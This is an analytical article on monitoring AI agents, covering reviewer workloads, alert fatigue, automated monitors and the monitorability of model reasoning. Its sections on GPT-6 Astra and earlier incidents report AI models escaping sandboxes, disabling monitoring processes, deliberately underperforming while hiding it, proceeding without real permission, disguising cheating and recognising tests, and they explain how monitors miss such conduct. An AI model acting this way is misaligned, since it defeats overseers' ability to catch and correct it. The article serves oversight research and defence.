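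Suppose 5% of the 100,000 traces are classified as high-risk and contain 6 of the 10 bad ones. The monitor would raise about 55 alerts on them, which would take less than five hours to review, but nobody would look for the other four bad traces. Those four may matter less, but only if the company has classified the risks correctly. An agent can also do serious damage through many steps that each look minor.

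Reviewers can also group similar traces and judge each group as a whole. If the 1,009 alerts fell into 60 groups and a reviewer read one trace from each, the work would drop from 84 hours to five. Grouping suits false alarms with a common cause, such as a harmless script that always triggers the same rule. But a bad trace can end up in a harmless group and be dismissed with the rest. The fly laboratory's agent produced a plausible speed from a single fly, and software that grouped runs by their results would probably have put that run among the sound ones.

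Another drawback of batch review is that it happens after the agents have acted, so it is safest where someone can still undo their actions. Bengio and colleagues mention a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that they can be reversed together. An undo stack would help with a wrongly edited database but not with an email that a customer has read.

Summaries of summaries save the most reading. One model summarises each run, another summarises a team's runs, and a manager reads a page about the whole department. If each level has a 90% chance of keeping a crucial detail, the chance that it survives all three is 0.9³, or about 73%. The losses may be worse for the details that matter most, since an agent's guess at one ticket price would look insignificant in a report on 1,000 completed tasks. A manager who suspected a problem could open the original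 trace, but would first need to see some reason for suspicion in the summary.

### The cost and delay of automated monitors

An automated monitor replaces human hours with computing costs and waiting time. OpenAI's 2023 warning that a second model could double the running cost assumed that the same model did both jobs. A two-stage design is cheaper, because the slow stage reads only what the quick stage flags. If the quick stage costs c₁ per action, the slow stage costs c₂ and the quick stage passes on a share q, then

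cost per action = c₁ + q × c₂.

In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the quick stage flagged 8.5% of real actions. Assuming the slow stage uses ten times as much compute as the quick one and runs only on flagged actions, the two stages would together use an average of 1.85 times as much compute per action as the quick stage alone. Running the slow stage on every action would use 10 times as much.

Mint also reports that safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development in one week of July. This figure covers all safety work, so it does not show how much was used for monitoring.

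Anthropic's online monitor usually returns a result within seconds. If the billion decisions all came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. A two-second check would slow it by about 2.5%, which most companies would accept. A person who took five minutes over each decision would make the agent nearly five times slower. Offline monitoring doesn't delay the agent, but it can only discover harm after it starts or stop it from continuing.

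False alarms are harder to keep down when agents deliberately hide their misbehaviour. ZDNet Korea's *AI 거짓말 대회 해보니... 클로드가 1등, 인간 감시관은 꼴찌* reports that on SHADE-Arena, a 2025 test in which agents pursue a secret harmful goal during an ordinary task, the best automated monitor beat human readers but still raised too many false alarms for practical use. Auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from ordinary coding work, where most actions are easy to recognise as harmless, so it would be a poor guide to the rate for hidden misbehaviour.

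### Tired reviewers and divided attention

The staffing formula assumes that reviewers handle the thousandth alert the same way as the first. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a reviewer who checks 96 alerts a day sees fewer than one real fault on average. People become worse at detecting faults during a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In a related problem, alert fatigue, people who have seen many false alarms start to dismiss alerts without examining them.

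Anthropic's paid testers showed a similar pattern, rejecting the planted dangerous command less often the more prompts they had already seen. Bengio and colleagues report that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and they cite Google DeepMind's warning that attackers may try to cause it. In the 100,000-trace example, an attacker who could provoke 1,000 extra false alarms a day would double the queue without altering the monitor.

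Cutting false alarms therefore saves time and gives reviewers better reason to take each remaining alert seriously. A company could also test its reviewers by mixing known faults into the queue. Twenty a day would add less than two hours to the 84 hours of work, and after 30 days the company would have 600 test cases, enough to measure the share of faults its reviewers catch to within about four percentage points. The tests would have to resemble real faults, or reviewers would learn to recognise them as tests.

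Supervising several agents at once divides attention in a different way. Suppose each agent works for w minutes and then needs a minutes of a person's time. One person can look after at most

1 + w / a

agents. If every agent needs two minutes of attention after ten minutes of work, the limit is six. The real number would be lower, because agents sometimes need attention at the same moment and people take time to remember what each one was doing.

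This limit covers only the attention that someone knows an agent needs, so it leaves out faults that the agent never mentions, such as the estimated aquarium price. Each participant in the opening Magentic-UI study ran three tasks at once, but the researchers didn't vary the number, so the study can't show how many more errors people miss with three agents than with one. To measure that, researchers would need to vary the number of agents, plant faults, and keep the time per agent realistic.

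### Can a fleet dashboard manage thousands of agents?

A fleet dashboard avoids the problem of divided attention because nobody has to follow individual runs. But a dashboard that helps an organisation keep track of thousands of agents may not help it find the few that have gone wrong.

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes the kind of information such a display would need. In its framework, a person sets an agent's scope and goals at the start, and the operating environment automatically keeps a journal of the agent's activity while it runs. Agents gain independence in four stages as evidence of their safety accumulates, much as driver assistance developed gradually towards self-driving cars. The paper describes a design and makes a reasonable case for recording agents' activity for as long as they run, but it isn't evidence that operators with the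 display catch more faults.

Anthropic's platform shows that a company can run 30,000 agents with some monitoring of every action. However, automated systems do nearly all of that monitoring, and the published counts measure its volume rather than its accuracy. The counts don't show that a person watching a dashboard could monitor that many agents.

A dashboard that charts the daily number of alerts would reveal only a large rise in bad traces. In the 100,000-trace example, the daily number of false alerts would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 32. If the number of bad traces doubled from 10 to 20, the monitor would raise only nine more alerts, far too few to stand out from that variation. Bad traces would have to rise to about 80 in one day before the total was two standard deviations above normal.

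Charting each type of behaviour separately makes it easier to notice a rise in any one of them. On a chart that normally has ten false alerts a day, nine more would be obvious. Separating the types mattered in a real case, when serious communication between OpenAI's agents rose during training. But more charts produce more chance spikes. With 100 charts and a warning at two standard deviations, an operator would get two or three false warnings on a typical day.

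These calculations treat agents as independent, which they may not be. Among 1,200 agents, roughly the number that used the message board before the Hugging Face attack, there are 719,400 possible pairs. Most pairs never interact, so the work of monitoring doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of pairs. But charts of individual runs would not show which agents had recruited which others. A dashboard for cooperating agents would need to show the connections between them. Bengio and colleagues still list governing systems of cooperating agents as an unsolved problem.

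### When AI systems do the reading

The 2026 Singapore Consensus accepts that people can't approve every action in long and complex runs. Bengio and colleagues recommend "structured human decisions at defined intervention points", with the amount of oversight depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They count batch review and AI-assisted oversight as legitimate forms of human oversight, alongside live monitoring and approval at checkpoints. The organisation deploying the agents chooses which methods to combine, and can relax the approval requirements as agents prove reliable.

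This position is practical, and it is hard to see an alternative at the volumes Anthropic reports. But an agent's record of reliability depends on monitors catching its faults. If they miss half the faults, the record contains only the other half, and the organisation may relax its checks because the agent looks more reliable than it is.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that when developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight, and they treat methods for verifying it as a research priority.

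A common objection to automated readers is that they may share the blind spots of the people they replace and of the models they read. Adding a second reader helps most when it fails on different cases. If two readers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

m₁ × m₂ + r × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)].

Two readers who each miss 10% of faults would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, 5.5% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if they always missed the same faults.

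Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives some evidence that people and monitors miss the same ones. The testers rejected 137 of the 937 commands that the monitor blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it would have allowed (5%). A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, and the simplest explanation is that some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the monitor. Park and colleagues' readers and AI judge also both missed most omissions in written reasoning when asked a general question about errors.

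The overlap isn't complete, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes a retrospective analysis of what was apparently an automated code reviewer. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they reached users. Those bugs had got past whatever checks were in place, so the reviewer could evidently detect some problems that those checks missed. However, the analysis covered bugs that were already known, and the article gives no false-alarm rate.

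A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also be misled by the same bad argument or hidden instruction, a risk that auto mode reduces by limiting what its monitor reads. Another approach is to use a different kind of monitor, such as ByteDance's AgentArmor, which Bengio and colleagues describe. AgentArmor treats an agent's trace as a computer program, turns its actions into a graph and analyses the graph for security problems. A persuasive explanation shouldn't affect this formal check, but the check can only find violations of rules that somebody has written down. A second copy of the same language model would be more flexible and easier to set up, but its misses would probably overlap much more with those of the first.

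## Whether findings carry over to other applications and models

A company choosing a monitoring tool usually has a different model, task and display from the ones researchers tested. It may also see less of the model's reasoning than the researchers did, because the vendor decides how much to release.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show

Chen and colleagues reported that in March 2026 all three companies showed users summaries in their own interfaces. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) used vendor documentation saved that May to compare the features offered to companies that build on the models. Outside evaluators sometimes get more access.

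| Who is looking | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the company's own interface | Summary | Summary | Summary |
| Companies building on its models | A feature for inspecting reasoning, and a count of reasoning tokens | A feature for inspecting reasoning, and a count of reasoning tokens | A feature for inspecting reasoning, and a choice of four thinking levels |
| Outside evaluators | Full reasoning for some models and tests | Says it would generally share architecture details that are highly relevant to risk | Says it may grant access to raw reasoning for a specific purpose |

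Ansari rates monitoring reasoning as "currently deployable", which means only that a commercial basis for it exists. A second rater rated it one step lower. Ansari also judged this kind of monitoring against twelve combinations of an adversary's role and skill, and found it adequate against two, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five.

A feature can also exist without working reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on long simulated hacking tasks before its release in September 2026. With 80% missing, a customer would have a 20% chance of receiving a warning sign that appeared in only one step's summary. If the sign appeared in five summaries and the gaps fell at random, the chance of receiving at least one of them would be 67% (1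 − 0.8⁵).

Companies have reasons to withhold a model's raw reasoning, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving it only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and evaluators. That would help them check a vendor's claims, but a company running an invoice agent would still have only the summaries.

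A company that sees only summaries of the reasoning can't tell whether the agent never considered a problem or the summariser left it out. It can't run the faithfulness tests that edit or shorten the reasoning, and it may not notice the reasoning becoming harder to read, because the summariser turns awkward text into clean prose. When OpenAI published examples of misbehaving agents' reasoning, it added plain-language interpretations beside the original text.

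One of AISI's findings shows what a summary could leave out. In simulated hacking tasks, Astra often asked the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its raw reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. If the summary omitted that, a deployer would see an agent that asked for permission and received a reply before going ahead.

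The deployer can still monitor actions, tool outputs and final answers. Token counts are also useful, even when the reasoning text is hidden, because a sudden drop in reasoning tokens means there may be less to monitor.

### Which tasks leave evidence in the reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that monitoring reasoning works best against harms that require complex reasoning and will miss harms that don't. OpenAI's tests of Astra mostly fit this. In one test, Astra had to secretly solve a hard mathematics problem while doing a coding task, and hide the answer in its code. Astra needed at least 1,000 tokens to solve each problem. A monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected the extra work every time.

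Results were less consistent on misbehaviour that takes little thought. In each of these tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave:

| What Astra had to do | Monitor reading only the reasoning | Monitor that also saw the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted server | Caught every successful attack | Caught every successful attack |
| Do the same after learning that a monitor reads its reasoning | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every successful attack |
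| Escape a restricted environment and disable a monitoring process | Missed some, especially when Astra reasoned less | Missed none |
| Fail questions about dangerous knowledge on purpose and hide it | Caught under 11% | Caught close to none |
| Fail coding tasks on purpose and hide it | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

An attack on a server is obvious from the commands, so the reasoning adds little. Deliberate failure looks the same as an honest mistake, so a monitor needs the reasoning to tell them apart, and Astra could keep its intention out of the text. The monitors in the last column also differed, since OpenAI used the first layer of its general monitoring system for the deliberate failures and monitors built for the task in its other tests. These figures are hit rates without matching false-alarm rates, so they don't show how well the monitors would work on ordinary traffic.

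Monitoring a model's reasoning can also miss what influenced its answer. When health questions included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Longer reasoning didn't fix this. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On this task, Astra would have been easier to monitor than Sol for a company that sees only answers, but harder for one that reads the reasoning.

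### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, better at controlling its own reasoning text, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. The system card and AISI's tests supply the numbers:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed instructions about its reasoning text (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
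| Obeyed instructions about its reasoning text (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberately failed questions caught from the reasoning when told to hide it | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
| Simulated coding tasks with a serious misbehaviour flag | 73 of 54,218 | 34 of 54,218 |

In one test, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, and it still answered correctly. This control over its reasoning is a concern because a model that can fill its reasoning with irrelevant text may also be able to leave out a bad intention.

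Monitorability fell mostly because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was often very short or empty, and on several tasks the gap with Sol largely closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. The difference was especially large at medium reasoning effort. Customers who choose a lower effort setting to save money may therefore also have less evidence for monitoring the model.

OpenAI still released Astra, arguing that a model's alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) is the main protection and that monitoring is an additional layer. It now monitors all of Astra's tool use, both inside and outside the company. The drop in serious flags supports OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better, but those flags came from a monitor. The same drop would have appeared if Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor's hit rate had fallen by about half. That probably isn't the whole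 explanation, because many serious flags concern visible actions, such as deleting data, and Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's. But the two layers are less independent than OpenAI suggests.

Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it recognised the simulated coding tasks as tests in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. With those runs excluded, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Apollo Research nevertheless concluded from its own tests that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often recognised evaluations and Apollo had little time to investigate.

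Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models but said its reasoning remained legible and informative. The model could control its reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro could at similar lengths. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control than an earlier version. The companies use different tests, so the sizes of these changes aren't comparable.

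### How the signal can weaken

Training pressure is one possible cause. If a grader takes away reward whenever a model's reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra came under no significant direct pressure of this kind, though its control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning.

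As a model becomes more capable, it can also do more between one written word and the next, so steps that used to appear in the text disappear. OpenAI found that Astra's greater control over its reasoning went together with a greater ability to work without writing any out. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning.

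The design of the network can move reasoning out of the text as well. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, describes reports that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. A looped transformer sends its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything, instead of once. If a network has L layers and repeats a block of B layers k times, the number of consecutive steps between written words is

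L + (k − 1) × B.

A 100-layer network that runs a 40-layer block five times performs 260 steps instead of 100, and none of the extra 160 appears as text. Kahn reports that looped designs can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so companies have a strong incentive to use them.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the method and taking it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring reasoning. He and colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder even without such changes.

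OpenAI is also quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its text. But looping would probably affect mainly how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that rose nearly ninefold on AISI's measure. AISI warns that this estimate may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training. Without independent access to the design, outsiders can't separate the effect of looping from the effect of greater general capability.

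### Different displays and outdated thresholds

Products also differ in what they put on the screen. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified six design patterns:

- visible reasoning, plans and actions;
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over;
- a "watch mode" that requires the user's direct supervision on sensitive sites;
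- rules that users can set, such as when the agent must ask for approval;
- a memory that users can inspect and edit;
- a display of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent works, and of whether it is still secure.

Many developers already show an agent's reasoning, but few show whether its sandbox is secure. Displaying sandbox security would be valuable because OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions before attacking Hugging Face. Feng and colleagues suggest that regulators start with features like this, which companies have little commercial reason to add.

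Similar features can also leave reviewers with different evidence. OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent normally take regular screenshots, but stop in watch mode to protect the user's privacy. A later reviewer would have no images of the most sensitive steps, so catching an error there depends on whether the user was paying attention at the time. The survey describes designs but doesn't measure how well they help people detect errors, so it can't show which combination works best.

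An old alert threshold can become unreliable with a new model, even if the display stays the same. Text monitors are easier to transfer than probes, which fit only one model, but the error rates of text monitors can still change. When OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on impossible coding tasks, the monitor raised more false alarms on Sol, whose reasoning contained temporary hacks that it later undid. Astra tended to describe its workarounds as ordinary code reorganisation, which made real cheating harder to recognise.

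A hypothetical monitor shows how much this can matter. It gives each run a suspicion score, which averages 0 for sound runs and 3.6 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. With a threshold of 2.33, it flags 1% of sound runs and 90% of faulty ones. After an update, the average for sound runs rises to 0.5 because the new model uses more suspicious wording, and the average for faulty runs falls to 3.0 because the model explains less.

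| Situation | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.33 | 90% | 1% |
| New model, same threshold | 2.33 | 75% | 3.4% |
| New model, adjusted threshold | 2.83 | 57% | 1% |

At 100,000 runs a day, keeping the same threshold would more than triple the reviewers' queue. Adjusting it would restore the old workload but miss over 40% of the faults. A company that tracked only the number of alerts would think the adjustment had solved the problem.

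A new task can have the same effect, because it also changes which behaviour is normal. For example, a security agent has good reason to write about exploits, but an agent that processes invoices probably doesn't.

### Proposed remedies

In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum asks developers to publish monitorability tests, avoid training reasoning to "look nice", and prefer designs that need written reasoning until other methods offer similar insight. The last two recommendations apply only "all else equal", so a developer could set them aside for a large enough saving. The Forum declines to recommend publishing the reasoning itself, as does *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, for a similar reason.

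OpenAI follows the advice about appearances by keeping reasoning away from the graders used in training. This removes an obvious reason for a model to hide its intentions, which is enough to make the practice worth keeping. But Astra's monitorability fell even though OpenAI found no significant direct pressure, so the practice doesn't protect against shorter reasoning or a growing ability to work without it.

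Davies and Bearman want developers to report an indicator for each of the five conditions on which they say monitoring depends:

1. outside access to the reasoning and relevant details of the architecture;
2. how readable the reasoning is, on a scale from 0 to 4;
3. results from several kinds of faithfulness test;
4. the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses;
5. how much reading the reasoning improves on watching actions alone.

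In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reported the last of these fully and the other four partly. Davies and Bearman let developers choose the test, which makes it harder to train a model for one benchmark. But it also means that results from different companies still aren't comparable, which Davies and Bearman themselves complain about. A small set of common tests alongside the developers' own would be a reasonable compromise.

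They also describe a proposal from Greenblatt and colleagues to report "opaque serial depth", the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. This would reveal a change such as looping before anyone had to find its effects in tests, but it wouldn't show when a model writes at length and still leaves out the important part of its reasoning.

Disclosure doesn't by itself preserve monitorability. OpenAI reported the decline in Astra's monitorability in unusual detail and released the model anyway. The company says it won't accept further decline beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, and it plans to explain its approach later. None of these remedies measures how well a deployer's staff will catch errors using its own display, so the deployer has to test that directly.

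### A validation test for a new application

Suppose a company wants to use an agent to check suppliers' invoices and approve payments. It could test a proposed display as follows:

1. List the faults that matter, such as a wrong total, a missed contract term, an invented document or an unauthorised payment. Include correct totals that the agent reached by a faulty method.
2. Plant the causes of those faults. For example, remove a page from a contract so that the agent has to guess a discount, or give it last year's price list. Let the agent run normally, then have an expert establish which runs are faulty. Editing the finished text instead would put the fault in plain view and hide any failure of the display to show it.
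3. Randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the display. The control group should have the same results, source documents and time limit.
4. Give both groups the same mix of faulty and sound runs without saying how many are faulty. Include long runs, since AISI has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in later turns.
5. Record whether each reviewer flags the run, how long it takes, and whether the reviewer stops or corrects the payment.

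To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 65%, the test needs about 170 independent judgements of faulty runs per group. But judgements by the same person are correlated, because some people are more careful than others. If each reviewer checks 40 runs, 8 of them faulty, and that correlation is 0.1, the company needs about 36 reviewers per group. It should also use dozens of different faults, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed one error 8% of the time and another 75% of the time.

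The results might look like this:

| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Minutes per run | Faults caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Display A | 65% | 20% | 1.2 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Display B | 65% | 10% | 1.7 | 5 | 1.6 |

Display A helps reviewers catch more faults only because it makes them more suspicious of every run, and it slows them down. Display B makes them better at telling faulty runs from sound ones. In a study without a control group or a false-alarm rate, the two displays would have looked about equally useful.

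If an automated monitor chooses which runs people see, the company should test the monitor on the same runs, with its production settings. The company should also recalculate the expected workload from its own base rate, which will probably be lower than the test's.

After each model update, the company should run the new model on the same invoices and planted causes, and have the expert label the results again. Reusing the old traces would only show how well the monitor works on the old model. For an 80% chance of detecting the changes in the threshold example, the company would need, from each version, about 100 faulty runs to detect the fall in hit rate and about 600 sound runs to detect the rise in false alarms. A smaller group of reviewers could then check the runs with and without the display, and the company could repeat the full test if their results had clearly changed.

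The company should run the same test when the reasoning effort, the summariser or the monitor changes. It may not notice some changes made by vendors, so it should also track the average number of reasoning tokens and the share of missing summaries every day. If either shifts suddenly, the company would have reason to retest before relying on the old detection rates.
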